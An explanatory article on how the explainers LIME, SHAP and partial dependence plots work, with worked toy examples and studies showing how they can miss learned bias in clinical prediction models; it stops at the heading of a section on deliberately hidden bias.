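# How explanations of machine-learning models hide or reveal bias: LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots and trust in medical decision support

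## What do LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots compute?

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. The facts are the model's inputs, and the estimate is its prediction. In a hospital, a model might take a patient's age, heart rate, blood results and past diagnoses and return the probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day. A program fits the rule to past records with known outcomes, adjusting it until its estimates come close to what happened. Lenders use such models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and courts use them in decisions about bail.

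Some models are simple enough for anyone to check on paper, such as a score that adds two points for age over 65 and one point for a fast pulse. Many of the models that predict best from tables of hospital data are far too large for that. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared model types on three medical datasets. Gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, beat both linear models and neural networks on all three. Such a model can contain a thousand trees, too many for anyone to look through and see why one patient's risk came out at 20%.

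A post-hoc explainer is a method for describing what drives a finished model's predictions. LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots are three of the best known. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinical researchers use LIME and SHAP to learn why a particular patient received a prediction, and partial dependence plots to learn how changing a variable affects predicted risk across patients.

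How often researchers use these tools varies widely by field. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis and found some form of explanation in 64, most often SHAP. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review of AI for chronic kidney disease, found an explicit method in only 16 of 169 studies. It adds that a study's use of SHAP or LIME does not establish that the explanations were stable or useful for a clinical decision.

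### What counts as a learned bias

A model fitted to past records learns whatever patterns help it match the recorded outcomes, even indefensible ones. A learned bias is a pattern from the training data that leads a model to treat a group of people worse without good reason. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unjustified differences in treatment are a concern.

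Probably the best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm predicted lower costs for them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

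None of this required race as an input. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, a policy paper on race in medicine, cites the case to show that an algorithm can worsen disparities without using race explicitly. Whether a model uses a sensitive attribute is therefore a separate question from whether its decisions or errors differ between groups. A model uses an attribute if its prediction changes when that attribute changes and the rest of the record stays the same, which anyone with access to the model can test. Checking whether errors differ between groups also requires data on real patients, including their group and what later happened to them.

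A finding on one of these points does not settle the other. Developers can delete race from the inputs and still produce a model whose scores differ by race, because other inputs, called proxies, carry information about it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of parole, where a developer may leave out ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect past racial bias in policing. Conversely, a deterioration model may use age, a sensitive attribute, and most clinicians would want it to, since old patients deteriorate more often.

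There are several ways to compare groups, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) lists the usual ones. Demographic parity requires that the model flag the same proportion of each group. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who really have the outcome, the model catch the same proportion in each group. Equalized odds also requires the same false-alarm rate in each group. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and it can also pass while predicting the wrong target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that models in the care-management case predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found no problem. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported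 in 2024 that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routine checks of deployed models.

### Four kinds of patient

The three tools are easiest to follow on a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose a hospital's model has two inputs, age (young or old) and heart rate (normal or high), and that the four resulting kinds of patient are equally common. The numbers are invented. The predicted risk of deterioration is:

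| | Normal heart rate | High heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2% | 4% |
| Old | 6% | 20% |

A high heart rate adds 2 percentage points for a young patient and 14 for an old one. The average over all four kinds is 8%.

The table doesn't show whether the 20% is a learned bias. If a fifth of old patients with a high heart rate do deteriorate, the model correctly singles them out. If only a tenth do, something in the training data has inflated the figure, and whether that harms old patients depends on what the hospital does with a high score. The explainers use only the table, so they describe how the prediction depends on the inputs without accounting for what later happened to the patients.

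Nobody needs an explainer for a model with two inputs, because the whole table can be read directly. A table like this for two hundred inputs would not fit on a page, so the analyst would have to rely on summaries of it. Here we can compare each summary with the full table to see what it keeps and what it drops.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it needs only to submit records and collect predictions. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain one patient's prediction, the software goes through these steps:

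1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record.
2. It submits each copy to the model and notes the prediction.
3. It gives each copy a weight, high if the copy is close to the real patient and low if it is far away.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the predictions, so that errors on the close copies count most.

The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

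$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $x$ is the patient, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on how many inputs the explanation may mention. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near the patient:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

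Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its simplified form (for a text, a list of which words are present), $D$ is a distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

With two inputs there are only four possible records, so the altered copies of the old patient with a high heart rate are the four cells of the table. If all four cells count equally, the best linear fit starts at −1% and adds 10 points for old age and 8 for a high heart rate. It gives this patient a risk of 17%, while the model predicts 20%. It is also 3 points off in the other three cells, and it gives the young patient with a normal heart rate a negative risk, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how well the line fits. That is sensible,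 but the estimate would not cause much alarm here, because the line accounts for 82% of the variation between the cells by the usual measure of fit (R²).

Equal weights leave out the third step, and changing the weights changes the result. If the patient's own cell has a weight of 1, the two cells that differ in one input have a half each, and the remaining cell has a quarter, the fit now gives 12 points to age and 10 to heart rate. Narrowing the neighbourhood further moves the figures towards 16 and 14. The figures change because the definition of "near" changes, while the model stays the same, and nothing in the method fixes that definition. In the chapter *LIME* of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with the method. The standard Python software sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the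 number of input columns, and Molnar can find no justification for that figure. He gives an example in which a different width reverses the sign of an effect. He also reports that repeating the random sampling can produce a different explanation for the same case.

LIME has found real faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations put heavy weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and its accuracy gave no sign of this. An auditor who uses LIME to look for a learned bias is relying on it to reveal, in the same way, heavy weight on a sensitive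 attribute or an obvious proxy for one.

### SHAP

An attribution is the number an explainer assigns to one input as its share in one prediction. LIME's coefficients serve as attributions, but they need not add up to anything in particular. In the example, adding the attributions of 10 and 8 percentage points to a meaningless starting value of −1% gives 17%, which is wrong. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method whose attributions always add up to the prediction.

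SHAP uses a method from game theory for fairly splitting a payout that several players earn together, when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In the method, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, the players join one at a time. Each player gets credit for the amount the payout rises when they join, and their share is the average of these credits over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is its prediction for one patient.

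This requires a prediction for a patient about whom only some inputs are known, and most models cannot work with a half-empty record. SHAP fills the gaps with values from other records, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. For the old patient with a high heart rate, and with the four equally common kinds of patient as background, the averages are as follows. With nothing known the prediction is 8%. With only old age known it is the average of 6% and 20%, which is 13%. With only the high heart rate known it is the average of 4% and 20%, which is 12%. With both known it is 20%. There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs:

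| Order | Credit to age | Credit to heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 8% to 13%: 5 points | 13% to 20%: 7 points |
| Heart rate first | 12% to 20%: 8 points | 8% to 12%: 4 points |
| Average | 6.5 points | 5.5 points |

Start at the average of 8%, add 6.5 for age and 5.5 for heart rate, and the sum is 20%, the model's prediction exactly. For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

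where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set that does not contain input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values and the background data supply the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs every fraction equals one half, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee justify this split with a uniqueness theorem. They require that the attributions add up to the prediction, that an absent input get zero, and that an input's attribution never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP's arithmetic to LIME's rules of thumb, but the theorem does not determine how to fill in the unknown inputs, which has to be chosen separately.

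The choice of background data can change the explanation. Suppose the analyst compares the same patient only with other old patients. The starting average is then 13%, and learning that the patient is old doesn't change it, so the attributions are 0 for age and 7 for heart rate. Both sets of attributions are correct, because the earlier set explains why this patient scores above the average patient, and the new set explains why this patient scores above the average old patient. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives a real example with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When one penguin was compared with its own species instead of with all penguins, body weight became the main reason given for the prediction.

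Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted linear regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if the weights are chosen appropriately. They called this procedure Kernel SHAP. In the example, the regression must match 8% (nothing known) and 20% (both known) exactly, and fit 13% (only age known) and 12% (only heart rate known) as closely as it can. Age alone adds 5 points and heart rate alone adds 4, for a total of 9, but the coefficients must add up to 12. The regression splits the missing 3 points evenly, which again gives 6.5 for age and 5.5 for heart rate.

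Those 3 points come from the two inputs acting together, which statisticians call an interaction. A clinician could not learn this from either explanation. The LIME chart would show age at 10 and heart rate at 8, the SHAP chart would show 6.5 and 5.5, and both would look the same as charts for a model that adds a fixed amount for each risk factor. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues concede that explanations with a single number for each input "cannot directly represent interaction effects", and they offer a separate calculation for pairs of inputs.

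An attribution does not measure how much the prediction would change if the input changed. Age receives 6.5 points, but the same patient would score 16 points lower if young, because the table gives 4% for a young patient with a high heart rate. Molnar warns against confusing the two, and even against assuming that a positive attribution means that increasing the input would increase the prediction.

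Attributions also describe a particular model, not the disease. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four types of model on the same ten inputs to recognise which of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked the inputs differently for each. Body mass index came last for two of the models, seventh for another and third for the fourth. For one participant, LIME showed alcohol consumption counting towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. The explanations may well have been faithful, since models can use the inputs differently and still reach similar accuracy. Someone looking for learned bias therefore has to explain the exact model that the hospital will run, because the explanation of a similar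 model may differ.

Computing the exact formula is usually infeasible outside toy examples, because the number of combinations doubles with every added input. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, used SHAP on a model with 1,714 inputs and data from 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. The number of combinations of 1,714 inputs has more than 500 digits. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast way to compute the exact values. For other models, the software estimates the values by sampling. In one common scheme, it draws a random donor record and puts the inputs in a random order. It then creates a hybrid record, which Molnar calls a "Frankenstein's Monster", by keeping the patient's values up to a certain point in that order and using the donor's values after it.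 It creates a second hybrid that differs from the first in one input, runs the model on both, and records the difference between the predictions. It then repeats the process with new donors.

### Partial dependence plots

LIME and SHAP explain one patient at a time. A partial dependence plot, or PDP, describes what one input does to the model's predictions across everyone. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it together with a method for building tree models. To draw a PDP for heart rate, the analyst sets every patient's heart rate to the same value, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model on all of these edited records and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other heart rates gives a curve:

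$$\hat f(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(h,\,x_{\text{rest}}^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the chosen heart rate, $n$ is the number of patients and $x_{\text{rest}}^{(i)}$ stands for all the other inputs of patient $i$.

In the example, half the patients are young and half are old. If everyone's heart rate is set to normal, the model predicts 2% for the young patients and 6% for the old, an average of 4%. If everyone's heart rate is set to high, it predicts 4% and 20%, an average of 12%. The PDP for heart rate therefore rises from 4% to 12%.

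The 12% also appeared in the SHAP calculation, as the average prediction when only the high heart rate is known. According to lecture slides for the Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning, this connection is general because SHAP software in practice fills in unknown inputs from background data, so it calculates its results from partial dependence values. The rise of 8 points also equals LIME's coefficient for heart rate when all four cells count equally. The results agree here because old and young patients in this example are equally likely to have a high heart rate.

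A partial dependence plot (PDP) averages predictions over edited records, rather than over the patients who really have a high heart rate. Friedman rejected the second kind of average because it mixes the effect of the chosen input with the effects of everything correlated with it. Suppose the two heart-rate groups are the same size, and 80% of the patients with a high heart rate are old, compared with 20% of those with a normal one. The plain averages are then 16.8% and 2.8%, a gap of 14 points, and much of that gap is due to age. The PDP keeps the same mix of young and old at both heart rates, so it still gives 12% and 4%. In that sense it isolates what the model does with heart rate. Molnar, in the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, describes the result as causal for the model though not necessarily for the real world. The curve shows how the prediction changes when someone edits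 the record, and lowering a patient's actual pulse might have a different effect.

A PDP shows an average prediction, which may not match the prediction for any individual patient. In the example, the PDP shows a risk of 12% at a high heart rate, but the model predicts 4% for young patients and 20% for old ones. Friedman proposed the curve as a useful summary when the effect of the chosen input does not depend too strongly on the others, and as a complete description only when the parts of the model simply add or multiply. Nohara and colleagues drew both a PDP and a SHAP plot for the score that doctors use to grade the severity of a stroke. The two curves were almost the same, and in both the predicted risk of a poor outcome began to rise at a score of three. But the SHAP plot also had a dot for each patient, which showed a spread at each severity score that the PDP had averaged out.

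### Records that no patient ever had

All three tools query the model on records that nobody observed. LIME alters the patient's record, and for tables of numbers the usual software draws each input separately from a bell curve that matches the column's mean and spread. SHAP puts the patient's values into other people's records. A PDP overwrites one column for every patient, so a heart-rate curve drawn at 20 values for 1,000 patients takes 20,000 queries, at most 1,000 of which match a patient as recorded.

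Two methods avoid made-up records, but they work only on models made of decision trees. Friedman's method computes a PDP by walking down each tree, following both branches wherever the tree splits on an input that isn't being plotted and weighting them by how many training cases went each way. The default SHAP method for trees works similarly.

A made-up record is often harmless. In the four-cell example, every combination of age and heart rate is common, so any record an explainer submits resembles a real patient. But when inputs depend on one another, as most medical measurements do, an explainer can make up a record unlike any real case, called an unrealistic query. Molnar gives the example of a model that uses height and weight. To find the partial dependence at a height of two metres, the analyst assigns that height to everyone, including people who weigh less than 50 kilograms. LIME's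 separate draws and SHAP's hybrids can produce the same unrealistic combination.

The model still returns a number for it, but the training data contained nothing similar, so training did not push that number towards a sensible value. According to a later lecture in the Munich course, Interpretable Machine Learning, explanations that rely on such regions are unreliable because the model itself is unreliable there.

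Suppose, in the same example, that the hospital never sees young patients with a high heart rate and that the other three kinds of patient are equally common. The PDP for a high heart rate then averages predictions of 4%, 20% and 20%, which gives 14.7%. The 4% is the model's prediction for a kind of patient the hospital has never seen. A second model could match the first on every patient the hospital has treated but predict 16% for young patients with a high heart rate, which would raise its PDP value to 18.7%. The hospital's records contain no outcomes that could show which of the two predictions is more accurate. A developer who wanted to conceal a bias could therefore alter the PDP by changing the prediction for these patients, while leaving the predictions for all the hospital's actual patients the same.

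## How can LIME or SHAP miss a bias that nobody tried to hide?

An analyst can run LIME or SHAP on a biased model in good faith, with standard software, and get a chart in which the sensitive attribute is absent or has a score close to zero. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one often doesn't fix another.

### A model that never receives race

Suppose a hospital scores patients for extra support after discharge, using a model whose only input is the patient's district. Patients in the north score 30 and patients in the south score 10. Half the patients are Black and half are White, and 80% of Black patients live in the south while 80% of White patients live in the north. The average score is therefore 14 for Black patients and 26 for White patients.

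For a Black patient in the south, SHAP starts at the overall average of 20 and attributes −10 to district. The chart has no bar for race because race is not an input. It correctly describes the model but does not show the 12-point gap. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes the same mechanism in a bank that uses zip codes in place of race to decide on loans.

Adding race to the record doesn't help reveal bias if the model ignores it, because SHAP then gives race a value of exactly zero. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, in which the protected input is the square of the other and the model uses only the unprotected one. The protected input's Shapley values are zero for everybody, but the groups it defines can still get different outcomes.

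An analyst who knows the city will recognise district as a proxy, but a proxy formed by several inputs together is harder to spot. In a model built on crime data, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found that the input most closely tied to race had an association of only 0.73 with it, and that combinations of inputs made stronger proxies. A SHAP chart would show each of those inputs as a separate bar, and each bar might be small.

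One response is to test the inputs before looking at any explanation. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for a single input. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, and lenders have to show regulators that they don't use proxies. The test looks for any range of values in which one group is concentrated, since a correlation across the whole range can miss a small pocket. It adjusts for group size by measuring how much a value multiplies the odds of membership. If the analyst sets the limit at a factor of 19, a group that makes up half the records must reach 95% somewhere in the range to meet it, while a group that makes up 3% need only reach 37%.

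A proxy can pass the test if the limit is too high. Living in the south raises the odds that a patient is Black from 1 to 4. This factor of 4 is below a limit of 19, so district would pass despite the gap in scores. Because the test checks one input at a time, a proxy made of several inputs can also pass.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, works from the attributions instead. An auditor trains a second model to guess each person's group from the attributions alone. If that model does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. In the example, guessing "Black" whenever district has an attribution of −10 is right 80% of the time. This test can catch combined proxies, but it will also react to differences that most people would accept. If one group is older on average, the attributions for age will help the second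 model identify its members.

### Inputs that move together

Now suppose the model does receive the sensitive attribute. Let *a* be 1 for patients from a minority group and 0 for everyone else. Let *b* be 1 for patients referred by a particular clinic, which serves only that group, and 0 for everyone else. In every real record *a* equals *b*, and half the patients have a 1. Three models compute a score as 10*a*, 5*a* + 5*b* and 10*b*. For each patient, all three produce the same score, so no accuracy check on real records can tell them apart. A training program also has no basis in the data for preferring one of them.

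SHAP in its usual form varies the two inputs independently, and the explanations come out quite different. For a patient with *a* = *b* = 1, the score is 10 and the average is 5, which leaves 5 points to share out:

| Model | Usual SHAP: *a* | Usual SHAP: *b* | SHAP respecting the correlation: *a* | SHAP respecting the correlation: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10*a* | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5*a* + 5*b* | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
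| 10*b* | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An auditor who gets the third model finds that group membership contributes nothing to the score, although the model scores minority patients exactly as the first one does. LIME has the same problem because it also varies the inputs separately. Its coefficients for the three models would be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, and 0 and 10.

Inputs in real data are rarely exact copies of each other, but correlated inputs have a similar effect. Salih and colleagues warn that an input strongly associated with the outcome can still get a low score, because a correlated input has already accounted for its effect. In their heart-attack example, most of the inputs were correlated, including high cholesterol and body mass index. A sensitive attribute that shares its credit with four near-copies could easily rank below inputs that matter less.

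The last two columns of the table show the result when SHAP accounts for the correlation by filling in an unknown input only from records that match the known inputs. Once *a* = 1 is known, *b* must also be 1 and the score must be 10. Whichever input comes first gets all 5 points and the other gets none, so each averages 2.5 over the two orders. The three models now look alike, which fits the fact that any given patient gets the same score from all three.

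However, this version of SHAP gives *b* half the credit in the first model, even though that model ignores *b*. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this version gave large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs. It is therefore unsuitable for finding out which columns a model uses.

Someone looking for a proxy might want this behaviour. If race is added to the district example as a column that the model doesn't use, the usual SHAP gives race 0 and district −10 for a Black patient in the south. The version that accounts for the correlation gives race −3 and district −7, because learning that a patient is Black already lowers the expected score from 20 to 14. But race would get the same −3 if patients in the south really did need less support, so the value reflects the association without showing whether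 it is justified.

### Settings that change the answer

Both tools also depend on choices the analyst may make without noticing. In the Section 1 example, age's contribution fell from 6.5 points to 0 when the background data contained only old patients. An analyst on a geriatric ward who used the ward's own records as background would get that zero without meaning to.

LIME's neighbourhood width can have a similar effect. Suppose a model takes 10 points off the priority score of everyone aged 80 or over, and LIME explains the score of a patient aged 85. If only the altered copies aged 81 to 89 carry much weight, the score doesn't vary with age among them, because they have all lost the 10 points. LIME then gives age a coefficient of zero, even though age lowered the patient's score. A wider neighbourhood that includes people in their seventies would give age a negative coefficient. *Regional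 Explanations* (2026) also found the opposite error, in which LIME gave weight to an input that the model did not use for the cases in question.

The way data are coded can also hide a bias. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) looked at a person in US census data for whom age was the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 bins of equal width and ran SHAP again on the same model, age fell to fifth place. SHAP assigns less importance to a value that resembles the background data, and "under 50" may be common in a dataset where an age of 30 is unusual. In some of their tests, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts routinely make such groupings, often because some categories are small.

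Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, asked how much of this movement is noise. Patel trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then repeatedly used LIME and SHAP to explain its predictions for the same 120 people. Random sampling alone changed the explanations a little. The rank correlation between two runs on unchanged data was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

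Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of a bin. With three equal-width bins, which recorded everyone under about 41 as 29, SHAP's attribution for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did between repeat runs. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. SHAP's ranking of the inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

That is much milder than the jump of 20 places, but Patel reports typical cases, while Hwang and colleagues also report extremes. An auditor worried about one person's explanation can't assume that person is typical. The list of leading inputs is probably more reliable than the sizes of the bars.

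### When LIME and SHAP disagree

LIME and SHAP can give different answers about the same patient because they measure different things. Suppose predicted risk rises steadily with age, from 5% at age 30 to 10% at 50 and 15% at 70, and the background data contain equal numbers of patients at those three ages. For a patient aged 50, SHAP assigns age a value of zero because the prediction equals the average. LIME assigns age a weight of a quarter of a percentage point per year, which is the slope of the line. Both results are correct, but an auditor who happened to check only middle-aged patients with SHAP would conclude that age played no part.

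Patel recently found that, across six ways of binning age, SHAP's attribution for age, as a share of the total, moved 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. With five or more bins, LIME's attribution moved no more than it did between two runs on unchanged data. But LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, so these results don't establish that it is the steadier tool. Patel suggests that part of the difference comes from how the tools are defined. SHAP's attributions must add up to the prediction, so any change in the prediction must be assigned to some input, while LIME's starting value can absorb it.

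LIME's explanations can also be consistent because LIME misses differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across sets of models that perform almost equally well. SHAP gave pairs of models different top inputs in 10–12% of cases, while LIME almost never did. The paper attributes this to LIME's straight-line fit, which tends to pick out the same dominant input every time, whereas SHAP preserves differences between the models.

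*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods gave substantially different attributions for the same model, and practitioners could not reliably resolve the disagreement. Choosing the most plausible-looking explanation is risky when looking for a bias, because the bias may appear in one that looks implausible.

### What an attribution leaves open

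Even when attributions are stable and faithful to the model, they only describe what moved a prediction. If a model predicts a higher risk for a patient because the patient is on oxygen, the positive attribution doesn't mean that oxygen is doing harm. The model has picked up the fact that sicker patients get oxygen. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations of this kind describe how the model works rather than how the world does.

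The same limit applies to fairness. The care-management algorithm from section 1 was biased because it predicted costs instead of illness, and attributions don't describe the choice of what to predict. A perfect explanation of its scores would have listed the inputs that drive predicted costs, and a reader could have found all of them reasonable.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explainers can never certify that a model reasons fairly unless the auditor adds assumptions about what causes what. This seems right, but finding unfairness is easier than certifying fairness, because a large attribution for race in a loan decision is a reason to investigate, whatever its cause.

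### Tests with a planted cue

Researchers can test directly whether explainers find faults by building a faulty model on purpose. They plant a spurious cue in the training data, which is something that correlates with the outcome there but has no real connection to it. They check that the model relies on the cue and then score the explanations. Most of these tests use images, where researchers know which pixels the cue occupies.

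SHAP has done well in some tests. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained models to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a blocked-out strip) to some of the images that showed the condition, varying the share from 0% to 100%. They then took the images where adding the cue had flipped the prediction, and scored each explainer by the share of the cue's pixels that fell in the top 10% of its attributions. SHAP scored best of five post-hoc explainers, including LIME. It was extremely good at finding the tags but struggled with the bright lines. SHAP works on patches of an image, and a small tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside one. Guided Backpropagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, scored about the same whether or not the model relied on a cue.

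Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, assigned species labels to bird photographs at random and then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The alteration was the only clue to the label, so a model that scored over 95% had to be using it, and 70% of their 100 training runs produced such a model. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall on the altered area. SHAP was again the best of five explainers, but it placed an average of 69% of its attribution on altered areas that covered 40% of the image. Random highlighting would have placed 40% there. SHAP also did worse on faint watermarks, which an auditor most needs help to find, than on conspicuous ones.

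In both studies the researchers knew what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the auditor doesn't. They planted a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They tested gradient-based attributions and two other kinds of explanation, but not LIME or SHAP. The attributions highlighted the visible cues in images that contained them. On images without the cues, the attributions did not conclusively distinguish the faulty model from a sound one. They also highlighted a cue that the model did not use.

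The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants spot the faulty models if they hadn't been warned about possible cues. For those who had been warned, only one method helped, and only when the cues were visible. That method measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

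*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives one reason for such failures. It found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted cue, but in a form that people can't see. A program that compares many explanations might therefore catch what a person would miss in a single chart. Zhou and colleagues advise that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known cue and check that their explainer finds it. A hospital could do this with a table of patient records by planting a penalty for a sensitive attribute.

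### An impossibility result, and what it leaves possible

These tests show how explainers did on particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general theorem about attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Second, if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own term. The theorem covers SHAP, which has both properties, but not LIME.

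Suppose an auditor wants to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near one patient, for example "the prediction rises with age" and "the prediction does not change with age". The auditor sees only the attribution. Then for any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the rate of correct alarms and specificity the rate of correct all-clears, each taken for the worst-case model. Tossing a coin does equally well.

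The model predicts 10% for the 50-year-old patient from earlier, and SHAP gives age an attribution of zero whenever the predictions at 30 and 70 also average 10%. Between 45 and 55, the prediction can rise, fall or stay flat, and the attribution is still zero. The proof assumes that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely there. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

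The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show that SHAP usually fails, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. SHAP's success on the planted hospital tags doesn't contradict this, because the tasks were very different. The earlier tests checked whether SHAP highlighted a whole region that had flipped the prediction, while Bilodeau's tests involved small changes to single pixels.

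The theorem applies only to inputs with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover a column such as sex when it has two. Attributions can mislead there too. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 12% for women with a high heart rate, 4% for women with a normal one, and 10% for all men. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, SHAP gives sex an attribution of zero for a woman with a high heart rate, even though the model would predict 10% instead of 12% if she were a man. Revealing her sex first lowers the expected risk from 9% to 8%, and revealing it second raises it from 11% to 12%, so the two changes cancel.

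Bilodeau and colleagues' solution is to choose a specific question about the model and test it directly, by changing an input and running the model again. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. By their formula, it takes five random queries to detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in a single input, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For ten inputs changed together, it takes roughly 20,000, which is still feasible for most models.

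For a yes-or-no attribute such as recorded sex, the auditor can run a simpler test by switching the value for every patient and counting how many predictions change. In the example above, every prediction would change, by 2 points for patients with a high heart rate and by 6 points for the rest.

Switching race in the district model would change nothing, because race is not one of its inputs. The auditor has to compare average scores between the groups to find that bias. Shapley's method can then help show where a gap comes from. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, used it to divide the unfairness between groups, rather than one person's prediction, among the inputs. In US census data on income, they traced the unfairness between men and women to age, working hours and marital status. An auditor would next examine those three as possible proxies for sex.

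## Can LIME and SHAP be made to hide a bias on purpose, and can an auditor tell?

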